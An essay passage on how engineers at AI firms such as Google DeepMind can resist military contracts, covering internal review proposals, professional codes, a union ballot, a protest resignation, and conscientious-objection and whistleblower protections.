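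Turner proposed something similar inside Google. His 25-page plan would have created a review body under the chief scientist, with two of its seven seats for the division that sells cloud services. The body could have delayed a contract by at most ten days, and a yearly report to AI staff would have disclosed any decision to overrule it. These powers are modest, which makes the plan easier to defend against the charge that engineers are taking over. Hassabis passed the plan to two senior policy employees, who never gave Turner an assessment. The plan's weakness was that it depended on one person, the chief scientist, being trustworthy, and the man Turner had in mind left within five months.

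Professional codes are weaker still. The IEEE's general code requires members to put public safety first and disclose dangers promptly, but it does not cover how this applies to weapons, which are meant to be dangerous. A code written for autonomous weapons was still unfinished when the Penn GRASP Lab called on technical societies to produce guidelines. Even a good code would be hard to enforce, because most software engineers, unlike doctors, need no licence to practise and could leave the IEEE and keep working.

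Union organisers at Google DeepMind in London want staff to have a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially technology that lets armies automate killing. On 12 November 2026 two unions asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reports management's reply that a union may negotiate over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts the company accepts. British law limits compulsory bargaining to pay, hours and holidays, so Google could lawfully decline to discuss the matter, though it is free to agree.

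Without such a right, an engineer who objects usually has to resign. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids, resigned in October over Google's military contracts. Her employment contract barred her from criticising the company for life. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), she spoke to the BBC anyway and said that colleagues feared retaliation. Google replied that it has safe channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation. Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to change the lifelong clause, which suggests that one well-publicised resignation can achieve something that a letter with hundreds of names did not.

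Engineers could have a right to refuse to work on a weapons project, modelled on British abortion law. Under that law, doctors and nurses with a conscientious objection need not take part in an abortion unless it is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. Engineers who refuse could similarly have a duty to help repair a dangerous fault in anything they have already built.

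People who want to report such a fault need a different kind of protection. American law already forbids defence contractors to punish employees who tell Congress or an inspector general about a substantial danger to public safety, but it does not protect those who tell a newspaper. An engineer who discovers that a drone treats an operator's silence as permission to attack could therefore report it lawfully. But if a weapon is lawful and well tested, an engineer who thinks it is morally wrong has no fault to report and can only refuse to build it.
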